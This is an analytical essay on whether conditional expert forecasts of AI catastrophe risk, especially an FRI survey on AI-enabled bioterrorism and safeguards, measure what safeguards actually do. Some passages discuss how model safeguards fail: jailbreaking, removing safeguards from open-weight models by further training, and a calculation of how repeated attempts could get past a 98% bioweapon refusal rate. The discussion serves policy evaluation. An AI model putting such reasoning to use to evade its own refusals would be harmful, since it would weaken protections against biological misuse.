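# Conditional forecasts of AI catastrophe risk: do they measure what safeguards do?

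## What a conditional risk question asks

A conditional forecast is the probability a person gives to an outcome, assuming a stated condition holds. Researchers who study catastrophic risk use such forecasts to estimate what safeguards achieve. They ask a group of people how likely a catastrophe is and how likely it would be with a given safeguard in place, then treat the difference as the risk that the safeguard removes. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), in *About FRI*, lists conditional forecasts of policies among its main lines of work, as a way to find promising policies. FRI builds on the work of the political scientist Philip Tetlock and has run surveys of this kind on nuclear war and biological weapons.

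Suppose a government is considering a law that makes companies selling synthetic DNA check who their customers are and what they order. The law is meant to stop someone with little training from using an AI system to build a dangerous virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Nobody can measure the law's effect on that outcome by experiment. A trial would need many copies of the world, some with the law and some without, and enough AI-assisted epidemics to count, and there has not yet been one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) notes how little data exists on harms that AI has actually caused. It makes a partial exception for biological weapons, where the lack of recent attacks at least sets an upper limit on the risk, but the government can't work out from that limit how far the law would lower the risk. So researchers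 ask people for estimates, as safety engineers in the nuclear power industry have done for decades when they lacked failure data.

### The parts of the question

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) put a version of the DNA question to biologists and forecasters. In an earlier FRI survey on nuclear war, reported in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked for the probability that by 2045 incidents involving nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The question specifies an outcome (deaths from nuclear weapons), a threshold (10 million) and a time window (up to 2045).

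The threshold can change which safeguard looks best. The nuclear survey used a high threshold, partly because the policies that best prevent any use of a nuclear weapon might differ from those that best prevent deaths on a huge scale. The time window also matters when comparing forecasts. The biological survey covered a single year, 2028, while the nuclear one covered about two decades, and a 5% chance spread evenly over two decades is about a quarter of a percent a year.

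The wording also has to let someone settle the question afterwards. Metaculus, an online platform that collects and scores forecasts, requires readers to be able to agree, before and after the event, on whether the outcome meets the terms. It gives "collapse" of the United States as an example of a badly defined event to forecast, and says a question about the country's score in a published index of freedom would be better.

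The next part of the question, the mitigation condition, specifies which safeguard to assume. "DNA screening is in place" doesn't specify where or when. One country might require it or all the major economies might, and a law that takes effect a month before the window closes can't do much. In the nuclear survey, Williams and colleagues told participants to suppose that work on each policy would begin immediately and gave a date by which it would be complete. The biological survey also included a condition about AI. Participants first assumed that AI had enabled a certain share of non-experts to make live influenza virus, then said how the risk would change with safeguards in place. Their answers therefore compare two hypothetical worlds, neither of which is the present one.

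Much of the dispute over these forecasts is about what participants should assume about everything else, which is easy to overlook. The nuclear survey explicitly told participants to consider only what a policy would cause, and to ignore what its adoption would reveal about the world. In the survey's example, an arms control agreement between the United States and Russia might lower the risk by limiting the number of weapons, and participants could count that effect. The agreement might also be a sign that relations had already improved, which participants were to ignore.

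An earlier round of questions in the same project did not include this instruction. Participants said how their forecast would change if they knew that some event would occur, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and the paper warns readers not to take those changes as causal effects. The questions in the two rounds look similar but ask for different quantities.

### Three probabilities

Let Y stand for the catastrophe and M for the safeguard.

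P(Y) is the baseline risk, the probability of the catastrophe with no condition stated.

P(Y|M), read as "the probability of Y given M", is the probability of the catastrophe (Y) in futures where the safeguard (M) is in place, regardless of why the safeguard is there.

P(Y|do(M)) is the probability of the catastrophe if someone puts the safeguard in place from outside and changes nothing else at that moment. The safeguard's later effects still count. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes his do-calculus as a mathematical framework for predicting the effects of deliberate interventions.

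The second and third quantities can differ because futures with a DNA screening law are not a random sample of futures. Governments might pass the law after a near miss with a laboratory-made pathogen. Those futures would be dangerous for other reasons, so P(Y|M) would be higher than P(Y|do(M)) and the law would look less effective than it is. Or the law might pass mostly in futures where governments are generally competent and cooperative. It would then look more effective than it is, because those governments would also reduce risk in other ways. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that a third factor influences both the adoption of the safeguard and the level of risk. The essay *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* similarly argues that a 90% chance of A when one observes B implies nothing about the chance of A when one brings B about.

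This problem is common in business too. *Causal Interventions in Bond Multi-Dealer-to-Client Platforms* (2025), a finance paper, points out that historical correlations may fail once a firm acts on them, for instance by changing its prices. If the data can't identify the effect, the firm can run a randomised trial, but someone who wants to know how a screening law affects epidemics can't.

P(Y) and P(Y|M) are tied together by arithmetic:

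P(Y) = P(M) × P(Y|M) + P(not M) × P(Y|not M)

The baseline is an average over futures with the safeguard and futures without it, so it must lie between the two conditional forecasts. A person who says the risk would fall whether or not an event happened has made a mistake. In the nuclear survey, Williams and colleagues discarded answers that broke this rule or contradicted the participant's written reasons. They dropped fewer than 5% of the forecasts they analysed, though 50 of 151 respondents had at least one dropped. The rule does not apply to P(Y|do(M)). If governments passed the law exactly when it would help, always imposing it and always forbidding it could both lead to higher risk than leaving the choice to them.

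The formula also means that the baseline already includes the safeguard, to the extent that the forecaster expects it to be adopted. A forecaster who puts the risk at 2% without the law and 1% with it, and gives the law a 50% chance of passing, will report a baseline of 1.5%. The risk with the law is half the risk without it, but only a third lower than the baseline. The nuclear survey compared its policies with the baseline. This probably distorted the results little, since the median expert gave even the favourite policy, a crisis communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states, only a 15% chance of adoption. The distortion would be larger for a safeguard that most people expect to be adopted.

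### From answers to effect sizes

Suppose a forecaster gives three answers about the epidemic (the numbers are invented). The baseline risk is 0.4% a year. If AI has enabled amateurs to build influenza virus, the risk is 1.2%. If AI has done that and the screening law is also in force, the risk is 0.6%. These answers give three measures of the law's effect.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
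| Relative risk | 0.6 ÷ 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Absolute reduction | 1.2 − 0.6 | 0.6 percentage points |
| Share of added risk removed | (1.2 − 0.6) ÷ (1.2 − 0.4) | 75% |

Someone writing a press release could truthfully say that the law halves the risk, or that it removes three quarters of the risk that AI adds. The second claim sounds stronger only because it excludes the 0.4% baseline risk. The percentage in that claim can exceed 100% if the law also prevents epidemics unrelated to AI.

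The absolute reduction depends heavily on how high the forecaster thinks the risk is to begin with. In the nuclear survey, the median expert thought the communications network would cut the risk by 25%, and the median superforecaster (a generalist with an unusually good forecasting record) thought 15%. The median absolute reductions, 0.85 and 0.1 percentage points, differed more than eightfold because the experts started from a much higher baseline. Anyone weighing a policy's cost against its benefit needs the absolute reduction, so their answer depends on which baseline they accept.

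Williams and colleagues report medians, the middle answer in each group, because a median is simple to compute and a few extreme answers barely move it. This is useful here because the middle half of the experts' baselines ranged from 1% to 18.5%. But medians don't combine the way one person's answers do, because the person with the middle answer to one question may not have the middle answer to another. The experts' median baseline was 5%, and a quarter of that is 1.25 percentage points, but the reported median reduction was 0.85 points.

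Ratios have the same problem. If three people's answers move from 1% to 0.9%, from 4% to 3.2% and from 10% to 2%, the median answer falls from 4% to 2%, a ratio of 0.5, but the median of their individual ratios is 0.8. Dividing one published median by another can therefore give a relative risk very different from the typical respondent's.

### Who answers, and how scoring works

These surveys usually recruit both domain experts, who know the mechanisms, and superforecasters. For the nuclear survey, experts needed five years of relevant work, or two years and a relevant graduate degree, and 110 of them completed the first round. The 41 superforecasters had outperformed experts and intelligence analysts in the Good Judgment Project, a series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments that began in 2011, or had shown similar skill in later exercises.

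The case for including superforecasters rests on their forecasting record, and there is some evidence that their skill extends to biology. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they predicted the results of one laboratory trial better than biosecurity and virology experts did. However, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, much of the evidence for skilled forecasting comes from questions that resolve within one to six months, and a forecast for 2045 is far outside that range.

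A scoring rule assigns a reward or penalty to a forecast once the outcome is known. One common rule, the Brier score, gives a penalty of (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If a forecaster believes the probability is q, the expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This is smallest when p equals q, so the forecaster does best by reporting q. Rules with this property are called proper.

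The organiser of a conditional forecast has to see whether the condition comes true before scoring it. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) describes a procedure in which forecasters answer two questions, one for each way the condition might turn out. The launch example asked whether Alphabet's market value would fall below $1 trillion, depending on whether Microsoft's search engine Bing reached a 5% market share. The community forecast was 56% if Bing reached that share and 44% if it did not. Once the condition resolves, Metaculus annuls the question whose condition was not met and scores the other like an ordinary question.

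If legislators pass the screening law, the forecast for a world without it can never be scored. The law's estimated effect is the difference between the two forecasts, so only one part of that estimate can be checked against what happens. The forecast that does get scored is scored as an estimate of P(Y|M), because the law arrives together with whatever moved legislators to pass it. A forecaster who followed an instruction to count only causal effects would therefore score worse on average wherever the causal probability differs from P(Y|M).

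Voiding can also distort incentives when the forecasts influence which condition is met. A decision market runs a conditional market for each possible action, then uses a rule to choose an action. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that if the rule always picks the action with the best forecast, even a proper scoring rule may fail to reward honest forecasts. Giving every action some chance of being chosen, and adjusting the scores accordingly, can restore the incentive to be honest. This remedy is of limited use here because governments do not choose biosecurity laws at random.

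Scoring is a weak test of catastrophe forecasts in any case. If no epidemic comes, a forecast of 1% gets a Brier penalty of 0.0001 and a forecast of 2% gets 0.0004, but one year without an epidemic is almost no evidence about which was better. For distant questions, the nuclear survey instead used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predict the median answer given by experts in the study. Williams and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that such forecasts can be as accurate as those scored against the truth. However, their reciprocal questions covered the baseline risk and events up to 2030, not the effects of policies.

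That leaves three ways to read the gap between the two answers. It may be an estimate of the safeguard's causal effect, in which case respondents have reported something close to P(Y|do(M)). It may be a correlation, reflecting what else tends to be true in worlds where people adopt the safeguard. Or it may be a policy preference, with respondents giving large effects to the measures they already want. A legislator deciding whether to pass the screening law needs the causal reading to be at least roughly right.

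## The 2025 study of AI-enabled biological risk

The DNA screening question comes from an FRI survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters about the risk of a large human-caused epidemic. According to TIME, FRI ran the survey between December 2024 and February 2025. The median expert thought that AI could roughly quadruple the yearly risk, and that a package of safeguards would remove nearly all of the increase. Williams and colleagues published the results in July 2025 with "the efficacy of safeguards" in the title. Josh Rosenberg, who runs FRI, told TIME that "there are good policy responses" to the risk. Both phrases imply that the answers estimate causal effects.

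### The panel

FRI looked for experts among the faculty of top-ranked molecular biology laboratories, members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (a research network), attendees of major workshops on AI and biosecurity, and researchers at think tanks that work on biosecurity. Of the 46 who took part, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and wet lab (hands-on laboratory) biology, 24% in biosecurity only, and 17% in wet lab biology only. Most had a doctorate (78%), and the most common fields were biology (46%) and medicine (26%).

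These experts should be good judges of how hard it is to make a virus. But the risk also depends on how many people would want to make one and how often someone would stop them. Those questions are closer to the work of terrorism researchers, whom FRI's summary doesn't list among the groups it approached. Recruiting at AI-biosecurity workshops probably also brought in more people who already took the risk seriously, since a biologist who thinks it overblown has little reason to attend. The superforecasters are a partial check on this, because FRI chose them for their forecasting record, not an interest in biology. Their answers about AI capabilities were similar to the experts'.

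### The outcome and the thirteen capabilities

Participants first estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert's answer was 0.3%.

"Human-caused" probably includes accidental laboratory leaks as well as deliberate releases, since the Forecasting Research Institute counted both in a later survey with a similar question. If participants in the 2025 study understood the term the same way, some of the 0.3% comes from accidents at professional laboratories, which safeguards against amateurs with chatbots would do little to prevent.

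Participants then revised their forecasts under thirteen scenarios about what language models could do. The scenario that drew the most attention involved the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Seth Donoughe, a co-author of the study, told TIME that many biosecurity specialists see troubleshooting as a major obstacle for terrorist groups. Donoughe works at SecureBio, a non-profit that built the test with the Center for AI Safety. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their laboratory experience, and 322 remained after review and editing, 221 of them with an image.

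In the scenario where AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on this test, the median expert's forecast rose from 0.3% to 1.5%. Some of the other capabilities raised it by about the same amount.

The timing of the condition is a little unclear. The summary by Williams and colleagues has a chart of the risk if AI "achieved" the results in the first quarter of 2026. The matching chart in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* assumes that someone performed the evaluation in that quarter. Under the second version, AI could have had the ability earlier without anyone having tested for it.

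Under either version, the condition gives forecasters new information. Giving an AI system a virology exam doesn't make an epidemic more likely, but a high score suggests that AI had progressed faster than most participants expected, that the models of 2028 would be better still, and that they might also be good at parts of an attack that the exam doesn't cover. A sensible forecaster would account for all of this in the 1.5%, so the increase from 0.3% to 1.5% is not an estimate of what troubleshooting help alone would do.

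The two medians also limit the probability that a consistent participant could give the test result. Someone whose baseline forecast is 0.3%, and whose forecast given the result is 1.5%, can give the result at most a 20% chance. The baseline averages over futures with and without the result, and a 20% chance of a 1.5% risk already accounts for the full 0.3%. The panel stayed under that limit, since most participants expected AI to beat the best virology team only after 2030.

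### From 0.3% to 1.25% to 0.4%

For the question about safeguards, FRI asked participants to assume that AI had enabled a given share of non-experts to synthesize living influenza virus, a more concrete condition than an exam score. The share was 10% in one version of the question and 50% in another. The median expert gave the following answers to the 50% version.

| Assumption | Risk in 2028 | Roughly one epidemic in |
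|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% | 330 years |
| AI has enabled 50% of non-experts to synthesize influenza virus | 1.25% | 80 years |
| The same, with AI safeguards and mandatory DNA screening | 0.4% | 250 years |

The safeguards reduce the annual risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, a fall of 0.85 percentage points. The relative risk is 0.32, so about two thirds of the risk is removed. Since each epidemic in the question kills at least 100,000 people, the reduction averts at least 850 expected deaths per year. AI had added 0.95 points to the baseline, and the safeguards remove 89% of that increase, which is why FRI says the measures come close to negating it.

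The 89% is also the least reliable of the three figures. If FRI rounded its medians to the nearest tenth of a percentage point, the baseline could be anywhere from 0.25% to 0.35%, and the risk with safeguards from 0.35% to 0.45%. The share of added risk removed could then be anywhere from 80% to 100%, while the relative risk would range only from 0.28 to 0.36. Both figures are also ratios of medians, so neither necessarily matches what a typical expert thought.

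The 0.4% forecast with safeguards should be compared with the 1.25% forecast, not the 1.5% one. Readers can easily make the wrong comparison because the abstract by Williams and colleagues gives the rise to 1.5% and then, three sentences later, the fall to 0.4%. TIME reported the figures in the same order. Comparing them would wrongly suggest that the safeguards cut the risk by 73%. FRI's summary has no forecast for a world in which AI passes the virology test and the safeguards are in place, which is unfortunate because the virology test is the condition that came true.

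It is also odd that the forecast was higher for the virology test (1.5%) than for the influenza scenario (1.25%), because answering questions about experiments seems a much weaker achievement than enabling half of all non-experts to make a live virus. With 46 experts, the difference could easily be noise. Or perhaps participants took the test score as a sign of how fast AI was advancing in general, and found that more alarming than one specific ability. If so, at least some of their answers depended on what they inferred from the condition.

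FRI gives no figures for the 10% scenario but reports that the safeguards brought risk back close to baseline there too. Presumably AI adds less risk when it enables 10% of non-experts than when it enables 50%. If the safeguards return risk to about the same level in both scenarios, participants seem to have thought of them as removing the risk AI adds, however large, rather than a fixed share of the danger.

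### How much the experts disagreed

FRI's chart of capabilities shows a 95% confidence interval around each median. The interval indicates how far the median might have moved if FRI had recruited a different sample of similar people. It doesn't measure how much the people in the sample disagreed, so it can be narrow even when they disagreed widely.

The later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute shows the spread of forecasts better. In it, 77 forecasters answered a slightly broader question, which counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage as well as those that killed 100,000 people. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, so the middle half of the answers differed by a factor of up to 200. If a forecaster at 1% and another at 0.005% agreed that AI would quadruple the risk and that the safeguards would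 then cut it to 0.32 of that level, the safeguards would reduce the annual risk by 2.7 percentage points on the first forecaster's estimate and by 0.014 on the second's.

Other estimates of the rise itself are fairly close to FRI's. In the later survey, the median risk was 1.3% if half of the novices in a future laboratory trial succeeded at its core tasks, against 0.3% if 5% did. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, modeled a narrower danger, an epidemic that a single person or very small group starts on purpose. He starts from the number of people with various levels of training, then estimates how many could make a virus, how many of those would be stopped, how many of the rest would try in a given year, and how often an attack would grow into an epidemic. He estimates an increase in risk of 0.15% to 1.0% a year if AI enabled a further 10% of science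 graduates to synthesize influenza virus and also helped attackers to plan. Among the reviewers of his work, the six experts gave a median of 0.1% and the five superforecasters gave 0.6%.

This agreement is some evidence, but weaker than it appears. Righetti is the second author of the FRI study, and FRI helped run his survey of reviewers. His 90% range for the risk with AI runs from 0.15% to 13%, so almost any answer in the FRI study would have agreed with it.

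Righetti's model helps show what a relative risk of 0.32 would take. He assumes that about a third of the science graduates who could make a virus would still get caught or stopped, and in his model the risk from this group is proportional to the share who get through. To cut that risk to 0.32 of its level only by catching people, screening companies and the police would have to stop nearly 80% of them. That is a very demanding standard for a screening law, but it is more plausible if safeguards on AI models have already turned many of the amateurs away.

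### What the safeguards in the question were

FRI's public descriptions only paraphrase the mitigation condition, and the paraphrases differ. In the list of key findings, Williams and colleagues describe the 0.4% as conditional on AI companies introducing measures against jailbreaking and on a legal requirement for DNA synthesis companies to screen customers and orders. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse.) Later in the same summary, they add a requirement that frontier models be proprietary, with closed weights, and specify that "major economies" have introduced the screening requirement. (Weights are the numbers that make up a model, and when a developer keeps them closed, people can use the model only through the developer's own service.)

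Requiring closed weights is a significant addition. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can run it without the developer's filters. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that users can also remove built-in safeguards by further training, and that nobody can recall a model after its release. Measures against jailbreaking do much less when a comparable open model can be downloaded. So if the condition includes closed weights, 0.4% is a forecast for a world with a far-reaching restriction on the AI industry; otherwise, it is a forecast for a world much like the present one plus a screening law. The longer description is more specific and is probably nearer to what participants saw, but a reader of the key findings alone would picture the world without the restriction.

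The legislator from the previous section, who is deciding only on a DNA screening law, can't use the 0.32 because FRI's text gives a number only for the screening law and the AI safeguards together. If the two work independently, their relative risks multiply, and many pairs of numbers give 0.32. Each could cut the risk by about 43%, or the screening law could cut it by 65% and the AI safeguards by 9%, or the reverse. These possibilities imply very different policies, because Özcan and colleagues also credit open-weight models with enabling research and widening access to powerful tools, and a rule that closes those models would give up some of these benefits.

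The question's two assumptions are also in tension. Participants had to suppose that AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesize influenza virus, and then that AI companies had put up barriers to exactly this kind of help. If the barriers work, AI no longer enables those people. A participant who reads the question this way will return to the baseline almost by definition, perhaps adding a little for leaks, without having to judge how well jailbreak protection or DNA screening works. Another participant might treat the first assumption as settled, with the know-how already public and saved on people's hard drives, and so expect little from the AI safeguards and have to rely on screening. The first reading better fits the forecast of 0.4% and the return to near baseline in both the 10% and the 50% scenarios.

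A legal requirement also doesn't determine how many companies obey it. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a proposal from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, sets a target of more than 80% of providers screening both orders and customers. At 80%, one provider in five wouldn't screen both, and an attacker needs only one such provider. FRI's descriptions don't specify a level of compliance, and a participant who imagined complete compliance was forecasting a different scenario from one who imagined the Institute's target. Participants asked to suppose that a measure is "in place" may well have imagined it working.

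In the nuclear survey, Williams and colleagues told participants to count only the effects a policy would cause. FRI's summary and announcement of the biological survey mention no such instruction, and they don't cover payment or scoring. Without one, some participants would reasonably have credited the safeguards with reductions in risk that came from competent government, which such laws suggest. The two documents also give few of the participants' reasons. TIME reports that in interviews researchers welcomed the efforts of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their models answering requests for help with bioweapons, which fits the low forecast but doesn't explain its size. The article cautions that very rare events are hard to forecast and that the participants had a poor grasp of how fast AI was progressing.

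### Which conditions have come true

The second of those problems appeared almost at once. SecureBio published results from the virology test in April 2025, about two months after the survey closed. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the virologists on matched sets of questions. FRI's condition compared AI with the best of five teams, which was a higher bar, so FRI and SecureBio made that comparison too and found that o3 matched the team. They thought AI had probably also met a second of the thirteen conditions, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

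So an event that most participants placed after 2030 happened in early 2025. Part of it may have happened before the survey began, since SecureBio later estimated that AI systems started to outscore human virologists on the test in February 2024, ten months before FRI began the survey. The participants had misjudged current AI capabilities as well as future ones, although they could hardly have known this because SecureBio hadn't published its results.

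AI has since moved well beyond this threshold. In April 2026 SecureBio tested two early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found that they exceeded every expert human score on its fixed question sets. OpenAI had switched off its filter for biological content during the assessment, so the results measure what the model can do, not what an ordinary user could get from it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people with limited training in biology performed at or above expert level on computer-based ("in silico") tasks when they had language models to help them.

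The influenza condition, by contrast, requires non-experts to succeed in a laboratory. The only trial FRI has used to test its forecasters found that access to mid-2025 AI models did not significantly improve novices' performance. The gap between the exam and trial results is a reason to doubt that the virology score meant as much as the experts assumed when they raised their forecasts to 1.5%.

Protection against misuse of closed models is the most advanced of the safeguards. According to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026), Anthropic now classifies content in real time and restricts the use of its models in high-risk areas including biology, and Google DeepMind has tied safeguards to formal capability thresholds. Meta claims that its Muse Spark model refuses 98% of requests concerning bioweapons, but a refusal rate on a fixed set of requests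 doesn't measure resistance to jailbreaking. Whether that rate satisfies FRI's condition depends on how hard people try to get around the refusals. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of getting through, someone who made 35 attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company can close the account of a user who keeps trying, so the true chance could be much higher or lower.

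The condition about closed weights had not come true by April 2026, when SecureBio was still comparing GPT-5.5 with leading open-weight models. Özcan and colleagues say the gap between open and closed models is closing rapidly. A later ban on new releases could not withdraw models that people have already downloaded, so this safeguard loses some value with each capable open-weight model that developers release.

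Mandatory DNA screening was still a proposal in the United States in mid-2026. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports on a June 3 letter in which life scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials called for a legal requirement. The signatories include Sam Altman of OpenAI, the Nobel laureate David Baker, and Christine Wormuth, who heads the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks. Wormuth called screening a practical and effective way to reduce growing risks. A bipartisan bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026, would impose the requirement. In the European Union, screening practices are uneven, and RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares three ways to extend them: voluntary guidance, conditions attached to EU research funding and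 procurement, and mandatory regulation. FRI's condition was that major economies, not just one, require screening of both customers and orders.

Even if they all pass such laws, screening may be less effective than it would have been in early 2025. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* explains that most current systems compare orders with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and become less reliable as AI helps people design sequences that don't resemble anything in the database. The essay therefore calls for better screening technology as well as a mandate. A forecast about "screening" made in January 2025 depends on the quality of screening the participant had in mind.

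### Did the forecasts move?

One of the conditions has now been met, so we should be able to check whether the experts changed their forecasts as they said they would. A consistent expert who gave 0.3% as a baseline and 1.5% if AI matched the virologists by early 2026 should have raised the forecast to about 1.5% on learning that AI had matched them, unless other news lowered it.

The later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) offers some evidence on this, although it was not designed as a test. FRI began work on it in August 2025, at least four months after the virology results came out, and the median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%. If forecasters had raised their estimates fivefold, the survey should have shown it. Its definition of the outcome was slightly broader than before, which should have raised the forecasts, if anything.

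There are several possible explanations. The later group was a different mix of people (30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists), and when opinions vary this widely, changing the members can move the median a long way. Its members may have thought that the AI companies' new safeguards had already offset much of the added risk, in which case 0.3% is close to what the original experts predicted for a world with safeguards. Or they may have decided, once AI had passed the virology test and no wave of attacks followed, that the test was a poorer guide to danger than it had seemed. This last explanation is the most troubling for conditional forecasts, because it would mean that people can't reliably predict how news will change their minds, whether the news is about a safeguard or a capability.

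Only the original participants can show whether their estimates have risen as they predicted. FRI told TIME in 2025 that it planned to survey them again. It could then compare each expert's new baseline with that expert's earlier conditional forecast, and ask those whose estimates hadn't changed whether the safeguards were the reason.

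## Other surveys of AI risk under safeguards and policies

Researchers have also surveyed experts about AI risk under safeguards or policies, but their questions are hard to compare with those in FRI's biological study or with each other. One panel forecast how many actors would be building the most advanced AI under different hardware policies. Another made estimates for 24 kinds of harm, assuming that governments and companies make sensible efforts. FRI's panel on AI estimated the chance of mass death if AI progress is fast or slow, and other panels only rated which measures they thought desirable or effective. Readers therefore have very little evidence for judging whether the biological study's relative risk of 0.32 is typical of AI safeguards.

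### Forecasting a step on the way to catastrophe

In 2023 Metaculus ran a two-day workshop with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose open letter had recently called for a six-month pause in developing leading AI systems. The workshop was held to find the policies that would most reduce existential risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend. About 20 subject experts and Metaculus Pro Forecasters took part.

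The organisers began with four scenarios for 2030, which differed in how suddenly AI advanced and how well companies and countries cooperated. With the experts, they listed developments that would make each scenario more likely, ranked them, and looked for US government policies and agreements between AI companies that might affect the top twenty or so. Teams then made forecasts.

For policies on AI hardware, the chosen outcome was the number of actors at the forefront of AI in 2030. The median probabilities of there being more than ten were 51% and 68%, presumably with and without the policies, respectively. If so, the policies would reduce the probability of having more than ten actors by a quarter, a ratio of 0.75. Calculating the relative risk of catastrophe also requires an estimate of how much more dangerous it is to have that many. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% with more than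 ten actors and 6% with ten or fewer (these numbers are invented). The policies would then lower the risk from 8.7% to 8.0%, a relative risk of 0.92. They could even raise the risk if the main effect of having fewer actors is to concentrate power. Metaculus acknowledged that the number of actors was only one of the effects that mattered.

This intermediate outcome is no easier to check than a catastrophe. An actor counted as being at the forefront if it had carried out a training run that used computing power within a factor of ten of that used in the run that produced transformative AI. So nobody can count the actors until people agree that transformative AI exists and on which run produced it.

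On average, only five or six participants answered each question. With six answers, the median is the midpoint between the third and fourth highest, so one person changing their answer can shift it noticeably. Metaculus warned that the forecasts had "low to moderate resilience".

One of the workshop's stories shows why it is hard to read such forecasts causally. In it, a terrorist cell uses a language model in 2026 to gather blackmail material on politicians in five countries, and the campaign leads to resignations, suicides and an assassination. The outcry makes governments cooperate, and the United States leads the world towards a treaty banning training runs above about 10^28 computing operations. Metaculus defined a "moderate catastrophe" as a disaster that prompts a public statement of concern from a head of state or senior official of one of the five permanent members of the UN Security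 Council. The blackmail campaign would easily qualify. Because the catastrophe leads to the treaty in this story, a forecaster who gave the story much weight would report a high risk given the treaty, even if they believed that the treaty makes everyone safer.

### A bundle of unspecified mitigations

A much larger survey did ask about catastrophe itself, with and without mitigations. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk.

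The study covered 24 risks, from toxic content to weapons. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people answered for each. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was in the five years to 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a global collapse of democracy.

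Each expert did this twice. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no mitigations specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". Saeri and colleagues did not list any measures. They kept the description short on purpose because they thought a specific figure, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor people on a number whose practical meaning even experts wouldn't know. They accept that different experts may have imagined different policies.

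Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, it stayed above 10% for five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. It did not fall below 5% for any of the 24. The averages for four of the risks with the highest expected severity were as follows.

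| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 0.56 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 0.57 |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 0.61 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 0.42 |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from what AI systems can do, whether through misuse, misalignment or accident, while "weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI as a tool. AI help with a biological weapon could belong to either category, so adding the two together could count the same harm twice.

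The fall from 18 risks to five is the result most likely to be quoted, but it depends heavily on the choice of 10% as the threshold. A risk that falls from 10.5% to 9.5% counts the same as one that falls from 17% to 7%. Saeri and colleagues use 10% only as a reference level and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks across it.

The design has an advantage over comparing a policy with the baseline because business as usual is itself a condition, so the gap between the two scenarios doesn't shrink when an expert thinks mitigations are likely anyway. The study also reports averages, which readers can subtract from one another, unlike medians.

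But nobody can credit any part of the gap to a particular safeguard. When the risk from weapons and cyberattacks falls by nine points, one expert may have been thinking of DNA screening, another of better computer security, and a third of limits on what AI companies release. A legislator can't tell whether the experts had the screening law in mind, and the nine points are an average over their different packages, not the effect of any one of them. Even if every expert had imagined the same measures, nobody could divide the reduction among them, which was already a problem with the biological study's smaller package.

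The word "cost-effective" also builds in the assumption that the mitigations work to some extent, because a measure that achieves nothing isn't cost-effective at any price. The answers can therefore show how much improvement experts associate with sensible effort, but not that mitigations work.

For some risks the condition also overlaps with the outcome. "Competitive dynamics" means AI developers or states racing each other and releasing unsafe systems. If companies and governments are all making sensible efforts on safety, the race has presumably already slowed, which may be why competitive dynamics has the lowest relative risk in the table. The overlap is even clearer for governance failure, because a government that makes pragmatic and cost-effective efforts is not failing very badly. The risk of governance failure was about 14% under business as usual and below 10% with mitigations.

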